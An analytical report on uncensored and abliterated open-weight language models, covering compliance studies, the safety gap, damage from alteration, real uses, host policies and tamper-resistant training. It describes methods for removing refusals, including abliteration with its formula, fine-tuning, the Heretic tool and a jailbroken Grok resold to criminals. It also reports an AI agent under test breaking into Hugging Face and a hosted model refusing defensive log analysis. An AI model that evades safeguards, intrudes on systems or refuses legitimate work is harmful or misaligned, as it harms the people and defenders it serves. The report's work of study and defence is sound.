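The mismatch is largest for hate, insults and violence. Only 53% of the uncensored models' answers in this category were free of refusal phrases, but the ratings imply that at least 87% were harmful to some degree. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 15% of all answers, most of them from models with their safeguards in place, warned the user and then complied.

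The pilot included two models without safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Each answered roughly 90 prompts, which is enough to show that these two rarely refuse, but not to show what is typical of the thousands of other models without safeguards.

The organisation's later test covered more than 130 models, and CBS News reports that every abliterated one failed. But models could fail easily, either by scoring below 90 out of 100 or by giving a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, and three in five of all the models did. The steep drop in Llama 3.1 8B's score after abliteration, described earlier, is more informative than these failures.

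These studies used different prompts and different rules for what counts as an answer, so the rise from 68% to 80% to 100% across them is not evidence that uncensored models became more compliant over time.

### Why an answer may be worthless

A model's willingness to answer harmful requests is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. CBS News reported that when a tester posing as a terrorist described a planned vehicle attack to the abliterated Llama model, it replied, "I'm glad you're giving me advance notice!" and listed 18 points. We can't tell from the length of the list whether any of the points would have helped.

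Harm ratings have a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues had language models read and rate the answers, and nobody ran the code or tried the instructions. Malware that looks plausible but crashes could therefore score as highly as malware that works.

In the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism judged that nine of the 27 models gave at least one weapons-related answer accurate and detailed enough to act on. At least seven of the nine still had their safeguards, so this is evidence that some models can provide dangerous information, but not that removing safeguards makes their answers more accurate or detailed.

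A direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, explain that they know of no such test and that publishing one could itself be dangerous. The researchers, from the AI safety group FAR.AI, instead measured willingness and knowledge separately and multiplied the results:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

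The researchers measured compliance with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and accuracy with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related knowledge. Models rarely refuse the multiple-choice questions, which are harmless in themselves. If a model did start to refuse, the researchers could still see which of the four options it assigned the highest probability.

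### Hidden knowledge grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests before the removal and up to 95% after it. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy on biology questions, which rose with size from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion.

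The safety gap is the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability with and without safeguards. The table shows how the gap grows, using the two accuracy figures and assuming that both models comply with 5% of requests before their safeguards are removed and 95% afterwards.

| Llama model | Accuracy | Capability with safeguards | Capability without | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
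| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.043 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

With their safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally harmless, so a developer who tested only those versions would miss nearly all of the difference between them. The original Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, because it complied much more often than the rest of the family.

The table probably understates how much more the larger model knows. Someone who picked one of four options at random would be right 25% of the time, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 0.25. If we subtract the expected lucky guesses, the smaller model knows about 40% of the answers and the larger one about 80%:

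(55 − 25) ÷ 75 = 40%

(85 − 25) ÷ 75 = 80%

In other respects the measure may exaggerate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the measure will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is equally likely to comply with requests it can and can't answer well. Choosing the right option from a list is also easier than helping someone work out why an experiment failed. The measure is better for comparing models than for estimating how much harm any one of them could do.

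The results still matter for someone with an ordinary laptop, because a small uncensored model will answer about as readily as a large one. But smaller models contain less knowledge, and the most common uncensored models have only about 8 billion weights.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so even the best uncensored model is limited by the open-weight model it came from, unless someone trains it further. The strongest open-weight models still trail the strongest closed ones, though the gap varies by task.

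In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. The two bodies tested K3 as Moonshot served it, with its safeguards in place. The safeguards did not stop K3 from trying to develop exploits, so refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

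The gap was narrower in the model-training test described earlier, where Kimi K3 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8 but scored about six points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sides have released newer models since the cyber test, so its figures show the gap only as of the summer of 2026.

Open models' lag behind the best closed model matters little for requests the closed model refuses, because users can't benefit from its extra skill. The lag matters more when a task is too hard for the open model, or when users can get around the closed model's refusals.

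Kimi K3 is also about 350 times the size of the typical uncensored model. An 8-billion-weight model that someone runs at home is much further behind the best closed systems than K3 is.

### Damage from the alteration

An altered model can also be worse than the original. One independent test compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an abliterated version that had about 216,000 downloads.

| Test | Original | Abliterated |
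|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) | 84.44% | 83.78% |
| TruthfulQA, choosing the one correct answer | 40.27% | 34.52% |
| TruthfulQA, several answers may be correct | 58.25% | 51.39% |

The first difference is small enough to be noise, but the other two are larger and harder to dismiss. TruthfulQA consists of questions on which a popular belief is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body, and the abliterated model gave the popular but wrong answer more often. Arditi and colleagues also noticed that abliteration lowered scores on this test more than on others.

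The cause is uncertain. Abliteration may make a model more agreeable and so more willing to repeat what people commonly say. Some of the test's questions may also be close to subjects that models learn to refuse. The model's producer calls the work a crude proof of concept, so part of the loss could come from careless editing rather than abliteration itself. Its faults still affect users, because the crude version is the one they get.

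Removing safeguards damages some models' abilities much more than others'. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that arithmetic reasoning was the most sensitive of the abilities it measured. Changes in scores on school maths problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points, which is about the size of the measurement error, to a loss of 18.8 points, which is more than a quarter of the original score.

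Small losses can add up in long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If an alteration lowers the success rate for each step to 90%, the rate for the whole task falls to about 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an altered model can seem nearly as good as the original in a short chat and fail much more often at real work.

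Fine-tuning can cause a different kind of damage by making models less accurate on factual questions. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the answers. Models that had lost their safeguards through fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, and larger models lost less. Abliterated models scored about the same as the originals.

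The same fine-tuned models had shown no clear loss on the multiple-choice questions. They could apparently still recognise a right answer but did worse when they had to write one. Trivia questions would probably not reveal weaker arithmetic. A claim that an alteration did no damage is therefore reliable only for the abilities that were tested.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj concludes on thin evidence that safeguards can be removed without making a model less capable. The basis is that only 0.6% of the altered models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. Those rates show that the models were not broken, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because a fluent answer with a wrong number would count as neither an error nor nonsense.

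### Faults that a beginner cannot see

A beginner can tell that a model has failed if it repeats one word endlessly, but subtler changes are harder to notice. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found several such changes by having models bet on whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall.

The experiment compared official versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model with abliterated versions by a single producer. Each model made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks, and had to explain each decision and state its confidence. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between an original and its abliterated version was a side effect of abliteration.

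| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | up 12.2 percentage points | up 7.4 percentage points |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | from 3.68 to 2.73 | from 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |

Both altered models became more optimistic and used less hedging language, so a reader who relies on phrases such as "there is a risk that" to decide which answers to check would get fewer warnings. The models' stated confidence is no better as a guide, because Gemma's fell slightly and Qwen's rose, though neither model became better at picking shares.

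A user could easily have mistaken the optimism for skill. In weeks when the main Warsaw index rose, the altered Gemma model gained 0.57% on the largest companies while the original lost 0.04%. In weeks when it fell, the altered model lost 0.61% and the original gained 0.05%. The index rose in two thirds of the weeks, so someone who tried both models briefly would probably have preferred the altered one.

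The evidence comes from one researcher, two model families and one producer's work. Only the rise in optimism confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance. The result on doubt words needs repeating because Fafuła settled on the word list after the run. It is unclear whether the same changes would appear when people ask about medicine or chemistry.

Fafuła also found a fault outside the weights. The altered Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, the file that tells software how to lay out messages for the model, so the model received garbled instructions. It still produced plausible decisions, and Fafuła discovered the problem only by checking the exact text the model had received. Fafuła then threw out the results and repeated the run with the correct template. A beginner with the same files would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

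A user can check an altered model for damage by asking it and the original the same questions. This works for trivia or arithmetic but not for requests the original refuses, because the original gives no answer to compare. To judge the altered model's answers to those requests, the user needs another source or enough knowledge of the subject.

When an uncensored model writes code that doesn't run, the user sees an error message and can ask the model to fix it. Nothing similar alerts the user to a wrong dose or a missing safety step before someone acts on it. This makes uncensored models less reliable for a would-be poisoner, but also more dangerous for someone with an innocent medical question that the original model would not answer.

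## Who uses uncensored models, and for what

A would-be poisoner and a person with an innocent medical question can download the same uncensored model, and nobody knows how many there are of each. The numbers matter because the worrying version of the skill-barrier claim assumes that lack of skill held misusers back. If it did, misuse should have risen as uncensored models became easier to get. The supply of these models has risen. CBS News reports that in autumn 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, though this figure probably includes compressed copies. There is much less evidence about how people use them.

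### Two counts of malicious applications

Two studies classified GitHub applications that use uncensored models, and they reached very different results.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they searched for | Model names, application terms, topic tags and certain developers' accounts | Names of uncensored models |
| Repositories found | 44,705 | 1,045 |
| Applications kept | 1,643 | 229 |
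| Who classified them | A language model, in one pass | Two security professionals |
| What counted as malicious | Hacking, fraud, malware, or content that exploits missing safeguards | Sexual role-play, sexual storytelling, hacking or malicious code |
| Classed as malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |

Chance does not explain the gap. If a quarter of the applications in the smaller study had been malicious, the reviewers should have found about 57.

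10a Labs classed the other 1,232 applications as "ambiguous" and had no category for benign ones, so even a program that summarises a user's private documents could not count as harmless. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, judged that most of their 229 applications had benign purposes. 10a Labs argues that builders deliberately chose to do without safeguards. That is doubtful for some of them, because its count includes applications that only recommend an uncensored model, and a builder may have picked Dolphin because Ollama made it easy to install.

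The two studies have similar shares of sexual applications. 10a Labs found 76 for sexual role-play and 16 for sexual storytelling, together 5.6% of its total. Lin and colleagues found 11 for role-play and three for storytelling, or 6.1%. Almost all of the difference between the studies is therefore in other uses. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, while Lin and colleagues classified no GitHub application as malicious because of hacking.

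The search terms may explain part of this difference, since terms that describe applications could find hacking tools that a search for model names would miss. 10a Labs also collected its data later, after applications had multiplied. But hacking tools cannot account for all 411. Even if 10a Labs classed every cybersecurity tool, malware generator and sexual application as malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must have been something else, such as general chatbots.

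HitlerGPT, one of Lin and colleagues' 14 applications, is labeled sexual, but it imitates Hitler. Its builder fine-tuned a small base model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The base model had never learned to refuse, so the builder had no safeguards to remove. HitlerGPT answered 94% of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, compared with about 4% for two ordinary models.

The 6% figure was checked more thoroughly, but it comes from a small, older sample. The 25% figure covers far more applications, but nobody compared the language model's decisions with a person's. The 25% figure may also include tools for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems.

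Neither percentage measures use. The 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' study had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. Without the 109 built on huihui-ai's models, the average is about five. A few had more, including a hacking chatbot with 201 stars. People can use a program without starring it, but an average this low suggests that most of these applications are small personal projects.

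### Websites and advertised purposes

Websites are a better guide to what the general public uses, because visitors do not have to install anything. Lin and colleagues sorted the 52 sites that used uncensored models by the services they offered:

| Service | Websites |
|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 37 |
| Uncensored chat | 15 |
| Hacking help and malicious code | 10 |
| Sexual storytelling | 8 |

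The rows add up to 70 because some sites offered several services. Seven of the eight storytelling sites also offered role-play, so 38 sites offered sexual content of some kind. Five of the ten hacking sites were among those 38.

The researchers' search method probably exaggerates the share of sexual sites. They started with 853 candidates from seven directories. Two of the directories list only sexual chatbots, and the researchers included every entry from those two. They searched the other five for terms that included "NSFW". Their search for models used the same terms, so it has the same bias. Among the models they found, about eight times as many advertised sexual or other adult role-play as advertised offensive cybersecurity. The true ratio may be lower, but sexual content is probably a much more common use than hacking.

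Some of this sexual content is seriously harmful. Lin and colleagues report that 29 of the 37 role-play sites offered characters that users could use to role-play child sexual abuse. They did not measure how many users did so. People had published such characters on Muah.AI, which had more than 14,000 active users according to its Discord server. The site banned these characters and began removing them, but some users evaded the rules by describing a character as an adult who plays a child.

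The hacking sites are harder to judge. Their home pages displayed sample requests, including one for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But one of the ten calls itself a "cybersecurity co-pilot", and a professional tester might ask for the same code as a criminal. Lin and colleagues classified the sites by what they offered rather than by who paid for it.

### Convictions, allegations and claims

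A conviction would be the strongest evidence of misuse, because a court would have tested the case. None of 10a Labs, Lin and colleagues, CBS News or WXXI News describes a conviction involving an uncensored language model. Such cases may still exist, since court reports can omit which model a defendant used.

The best-known conviction involving a chatbot is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. A British court convicted him of treason. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, according to Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026). His case is not an example of uncensored model use. His arrest came more than two months before the first model in Lin and colleagues' collection appeared on Hugging Face.

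*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a May 2026 charge sheet about a bombing in Delhi. Indian prosecutors reportedly accuse the main suspect of using ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a rocket and mix its ingredients. Even if a court accepted the allegation, it would not be evidence that removing safeguards takes less skill than it used to, because ChatGPT is a hosted service with OpenAI's own safeguards.

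Other evidence comes from what people say online. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found the post, but WXXI does not mention anyone identifying the model or confirming that the person had used it. Several people on X said that they had made pornography with abliterated models. These are anecdotes, and the people telling them may be boasting or lying. No one knows whether the forum member who wanted help with scam calls ever used Heretic, either.

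Even a working criminal service may not use an uncensored model. Kriminal.ai sells subscriptions to criminals and promises a chatbot with no filters. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers at the security company ThreatDown traced it to Grok, a model that xAI runs on its own servers. The seller had jailbroken Grok and was reselling access. A researcher who relied on the advertisement would have mistakenly counted Kriminal.ai as evidence about open-weight models.

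### Why local use is hard to observe

When someone runs a model at home, investigators have no account to trace and no company to ask for records. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 30 of the 52 websites they studied by monitoring network traffic, but a model running locally produces no traffic to monitor. Its output usually doesn't help either, because a scam message written with an uncensored model looks like any other scam message.

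The known cases therefore probably overrepresent hosted services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 criminals use a hosted chatbot and another 300 use a local model. If investigators discover 10% of the hosted users and 1% of the local users, they will know of 30 hosted cases and only three local ones.

The lack of cases is more informative for terrorism than for fraud or sexual content. After an attack, police usually seize the attacker's computers and phones, which might hold a model and saved conversations. By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help in a real plot or attack, so investigators do find some AI use. Apart from the extremist chatbot mentioned earlier, the organisation found no such use of stripped models, which suggests that most of the known plotters used other tools. But Adam Hadley, the organisation's director,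 warns that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and tools like Heretic had been available for less than a year.

These cases give little support to the premise about skill. People who wanted help with violence or crime could often get it from mainstream models by asking or by paying for a jailbreak, so being unable to remove a model's safeguards did not stop them.

Kriminal.ai also complicates the test. Its customers pay for something similar to what free uncensored models offer, perhaps because they can't set one up or don't want the trouble. If they can't set one up, some would-be misusers still face a skill barrier, and the current level of misuse doesn't show what they would do if that barrier were gone.

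### Legitimate uses

Security testers have a reason to want a model that does not refuse, because their work is attacking systems with permission. A co-founder of the company Abliteration told TechCrunch that its service helps defenders work faster by imitating attackers, according to SC Media. Some security firms find such models useful for advanced simulated attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for the purpose. The second group's preference suggests that testers don't always need a general-purpose uncensored model, though they may still need one that refuses less than usual.

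Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens abliterated models to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. His objection applies more strongly to selling access to anyone with an account than to use by professional testers.

Uncensored models have uses in law enforcement, content moderation and safety research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that law enforcement may use altered models to simulate possible attacks. Noam Schwartz of Alice said such models can help catch criminals. Moderators need examples of threats, scams and abuse to train and test their filters, and an ordinary model may refuse to write them. Lin and colleagues gave uncensored models harmful prompts and compiled the answers into a benchmark for other safety researchers.

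Writers may want uncensored models to help them write a convincing murderer or an explicit love scene. Lin and colleagues found 2,369 models that advertised sexual storytelling, which they class as a malicious service. That label is hard to justify for stories about adults, which are legal in many countries. If sexual role-play and storytelling were not classed as malicious, none of their 14 GitHub applications would count as malicious, except perhaps HitlerGPT. Another 390 models advertised medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models may refuse reasonable questions.

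The best-documented example of a mistaken refusal comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and took tens of thousands of automated actions. According to Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the attack logs, and the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the logs and stolen credentials away from an outside company.

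Ng, a prominent advocate of open models, presents the episode as proof that open weights make people safer. The episode is good evidence that a refusal can obstruct a defender at a bad moment, and that running a model privately has advantages. It is much weaker evidence for removing safeguards, because GLM 5.2 was not an uncensored derivative. Hugging Face needed a model that could distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out, and an ordinary open-weight model was enough. An uncensored model would have been useful only if every suitable ordinary model had refused.

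Nobody has measured how much use of uncensored models is legitimate. People who run them at home leave few traces, whether their purpose is legitimate or criminal, and security testers have little reason to disclose which model they used to test a client's system.

### The argument from concentrated power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, defended uncensored models in general rather than for any particular use. He told NPR that very few companies decide what AI may say, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also argued that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their advantage would become permanent. He compared AI to a search engine and considered criminal use unavoidable because AI is a tool.

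The argument has some force, because developers can use versions of their models that they never release to the public, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss for biological and cyber tasks. A company can also choose what its models refuse to suit its lawyers or a government, and people who disagree cannot vote the company out.

However, refusals account for only part of the advantage that Weidmann feared. The most capable models are closed, and removing refusals from a small open model adds neither knowledge nor computing power. Publishing the weights of strong models spreads power far more than removing refusals from weak ones. Refusals matter most when they block a whole kind of work, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

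The people who gain power may also use it against others. Hadley observes that AI lets small violent groups take on much larger organisations, including states, which they could not previously match. This is the same levelling that Weidmann wanted, but here it helps violent groups. Anyone defending unrestricted access for everyone has to explain why the benefits to ordinary users outweigh the help it gives these groups, and Weidmann's comparison with a search engine does not settle that. A search engine finds a page about bombs, but an abliterated model may also praise the plan, which Hunter worries could push an isolated person further towards violence.

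Weidmann's two claims are also in tension. Access to an unrestricted model is unlikely to decide who holds power permanently if the model is only a better search engine, and a model powerful enough to decide that could probably also do serious harm. He could reply that search engines themselves confer a great deal of power, but that would make the comparison less reassuring about misuse.

Ng shares his distrust of large companies but not his conclusion. Ng opposes what he regards as excessive refusals and accuses some AI companies of stoking fears to hamper competitors. But he thinks models should refuse to give detailed directions for harming people or to help with clearly criminal acts. On this view, developers should publish weights and write narrower refusals, which users would have less reason to remove.

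### Whether terrorists would want a stripped model

Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a pocket timer made for motorists who parked at meters. The researchers draw on two lists of qualities that attract violent groups to a technology, such as being easy to conceal, simple and effective, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested either list. They group these qualities into what a tool can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what it achieves.

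Generative AI is easy to get and can save time on propaganda and research, but the researchers find little evidence that it gives terrorists new ways to attack. They also describe tools that seem helpful but aren't, which would include a model stripped of its safeguards that gives fluent but wrong instructions. CSIS adds that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade. Trying a new method is risky for a group whose existing methods work, because a failed attack wastes scarce resources and may expose its members.

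Hadley agrees with almost all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a frontier model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is now cheap, simple and easy to adapt, with no account, no logs and no provider that can cut off access. Terrorists' preference for simple tools should therefore make them more likely to use one.

He is right that a lack of simplicity is no longer a major drawback of these models, and that they offer more privacy than ChatGPT. But no single model currently has all the qualities he describes. A model that runs on a cheap laptop is far less capable than frontier models, while one as large as Kimi K3 needs expensive machines or a hosting company, which could keep records. Removing safeguards can also do hidden damage that makes a model less reliable.

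Hadley worries more about individuals who radicalise themselves than about established organisations, and his case is stronger about individuals. A lone attacker has no experienced colleague to ask and may value encouragement as much as instructions. CSIS expects AI to make such people modestly more competent, but notes that untrained attackers often fail because of stress or poor logistics, which a chatbot cannot remove. In a Hudson Institute analysis, Broekaert and Clarke similarly find that AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely scenarios, such as help with propaganda or planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can build up.

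The disagreement depends partly on why terrorists have made so little use of AI. Glazzard and colleagues cite an unpublished paper by the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer, who observes that jihadis do not appear to be using generative AI and attributes this to a lack of operational need. They also suggest that some may fear surveillance. Running a model locally with its safeguards removed avoids much of that risk, so if fear of surveillance is the main reason, terrorists should begin to use local models as they learn about them. Easier access will make little difference if Hegghammer is right, at least until AI solves a problem that terrorists have.

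## What hosts, developers and lawmakers can still do

Hosts can make uncensored models harder to find, and developers can try to make future models harder to alter. These measures affect different people. Deleting a popular model's page may stop a beginner who knows of no other site, but it does little to stop a producer who can make another copy and upload it within the hour.

### Hugging Face's rules and practice

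Hugging Face can delete a model, suspend the uploader's account or make the model less prominent on the site. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, summarises the rules as of August 2026. They ban sexual material involving minors and illegal content. Before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. The rules also let Hugging Face act on content outside the listed categories.

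These rules mostly concern what a model is for or what it might produce. Hugging Face says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it built the policy around consent, covering what users see and how people's identities are represented. That focus suits unwanted pornography and deepfakes better than it suits a general text model that has stopped refusing requests.

Lin and colleagues report that, in practice, Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only when users flag them. The researchers found a "Not-For-All-Audience" warning on 16.52% of the models they studied and took it to mean that those models had broken the content policy. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the label as a way to help people avoid violent and sexual content they did not ask for. Visitors to a labelled page can dismiss the warning popup by clicking "View Content", and users can turn the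 popups off permanently. The label therefore wouldn't stop anyone from getting a model, even if every uncensored model had it.

After pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Hugging Face changed its terms to require users to reduce risks before uploading models. eSafety compares model hosts to app stores and calls them gatekeepers. It told Cyber Daily that Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. According to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, Hugging Face must enforce the new terms when it becomes aware of a breach or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million.

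The new terms, read literally, could cover most abliterated models, because removing refusals makes pro-terror text easier to generate. Hugging Face does not seem to read them that way. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) had recorded the new terms by April 2026, but in the autumn the site still hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertised as uncensored. A host also has little reason to look for breaches if its duty begins only when it learns of one.

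Stricter enforcement would mainly affect end users, who would need to know of another site or get a link from someone. It would do little to stop people who can run Heretic, because they start from official models that would stay on the site. Security testers, moderators and novelists would also lose their easiest source of uncensored models. Hugging Face could preserve access for some of them by asking for an account and a stated purpose before a download, but this would be easier for a tester whose employer can vouch for them than for a novelist.

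### Searching without waiting for reports

Lin and colleagues want hosts to look for uncensored models themselves. Their classifier, UFinder, could make a first selection, but even a low error rate causes trouble on a large site. In their test it put about 1.15% of models in the wrong class. Suppose it made the same share of errors on a hub with 700,000 language models, 11,600 of them uncensored:

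correctly flagged = 11,600 × 98.85% ≈ 11,470

wrongly flagged = 688,400 × 1.15% ≈ 7,920

About 41% of the models UFinder flagged would be ordinary ones, so a hub that deleted every flagged model would remove thousands by mistake. The hub could instead test the flagged models with harmful prompts. There would be only about 19,400 of them, and at ten minutes each, ten computers could install them all in two weeks. The real error rate could well be higher, because UFinder's test used models that were fairly easy to tell apart.

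The researchers reported their findings to Hugging Face and five other hosts. Two of them, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services. OpenCSG's promise matters more because that site hosted far more of the models.

### Redistributors or producers

10a Labs argues that acting against a few redistributors would reduce availability more than acting against a similar number of producers. Page counts support this. The three busiest redistributors made 4,205 compressed copies, while the 22 busiest producers made about 1,080 originals.

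However, deleting a copy makes a model unavailable only if no other copy exists. Suppose each copy has a 52% chance of belonging to one of the three accounts, independently of the others. Deleting the accounts would then remove every compressed copy of 52% of the models that have one copy, 27% of those with two, and 0.3% of those with nine, so the models that disappeared would mostly be obscure ones. In reality, popular models would be even less likely to disappear, because a single account is unlikely to have made all nine copies.

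Other people could also replace the missing copies, because the originals would still be online, conversion takes little skill, and Hugging Face hosts a service that does it. The site's leading redistributor has already changed once, when mradermacher overtook TheBloke. A ban would therefore make copies scarcer for a while, perhaps for longer if Hugging Face also blocked uncensored models from its conversion service.

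How much time is hard to say. Triangle104's 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs does not say whether the site or the account's owner removed them. Researchers could use the disappearance as a test by checking how many of those models still have a compressed copy and how soon new copies appeared.

Image models offer a rough comparison, in which a large deletion by one host did not move the whole collection to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the host Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. Users re-uploaded about 5,000 of them, or at most a tenth, to Hugging Face. Others may have resurfaced elsewhere, and the ones people saved were probably those most in demand.

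Hugging Face hosts both producers and redistributors, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Where its lineage records are complete enough, it could delete an original together with its copies. For huihui-ai, that would remove about 2,000 repositories, more than the second and third largest redistributors made combined. 10a Labs' comparison assumes that a host removes only a producer's own pages and leaves the copies up.

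### Models trained to resist tampering

Developers can try to make refusals survive attempts to remove them. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, usually testing each against attacks they chose themselves. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning. To simulate a capable attacker, a program tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack, then kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth.

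The researchers rated the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest attack was usually fine-tuning on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes these as 21 of the most popular open-weight models. That is an overstatement, since the list includes base models and five experimental versions of one Llama model, and none has more than 8 billion weights. But larger models did no better in preliminary tests. Fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples took a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93.

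The five experimental versions had extra defences, which mostly failed. The most effective, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Few people would choose such a model for ordinary work, so its safeguards would protect very little.

### Stopping experts and stopping packaged tools

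A defence against packaged tools only has to make existing programs fail when a beginner runs them, whereas a defence against experts has to withstand anyone with the weights, time and skill to try different methods. Hossain and colleagues tested two defences against a weaker form of fine-tuning, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful training examples. These experiments did not include Heretic or any other form of abliteration.

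| Model and defence | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, tuned defence | Full-strength attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B base model with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR-V | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

The Qwen result is impressive, but the researchers tuned each defence against the same weak attack they used to test it. That attack is also closer to a business training a model on carelessly chosen data than to a producer removing its refusals, since a producer can make every example harmful. A defence like this could prevent much accidental damage without stopping anyone who wants to remove the refusals.

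Packaged tools also narrow the gap between beginners and experts. Heretic searches through settings automatically, much as the researchers' program did, so a defence that fails against a patient expert may also fail against a beginner using Heretic. To defeat the tool, a model developer would have to make its method fail whatever the settings, for instance by spreading refusal across so many directions that suppressing a few has little effect. Someone would then have to rewrite Heretic, which might take longer now that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's project has no maintainer, though anyone can still adapt the code.

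Resistance to packaged tools would restore the skill barrier for people who want to alter a model themselves, but end users need only one expert to succeed and upload the result. In the earlier invented example, cutting the number of people who can remove the safeguards from 500 to 50 lowers the chance of an upload from almost 100% to 64%. This resistance would probably protect obscure models best, because experts have little reason to spend a weekend on them.

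### Safety training from the start

Safety pretraining begins earlier than ordinary refusal training. Developers filter unsafe text out of the pretraining data, rewrite some of it as educational or cautionary material, tag harmful passages, and include examples of refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these steps help a model withstand abliteration.

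They used versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and applied a simple form of abliteration while the model was running:

edited activations = activations − α × (activations · v) × v

Here v is the refusal direction, with a length of 1. The product in brackets measures how far the activations point along it, and α sets how much of that to remove. If the product is 3, an α of 1 removes all of it and an α of 0.5 leaves 1.5.

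The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit. The version trained with all four steps lost the fewest refusals. Another version, trained on filtered and rewritten text without tags or refusal examples, refused more harmful requests than any other before the edit but answered many of them afterwards. A high refusal rate at release is therefore poor evidence that the refusals will last.

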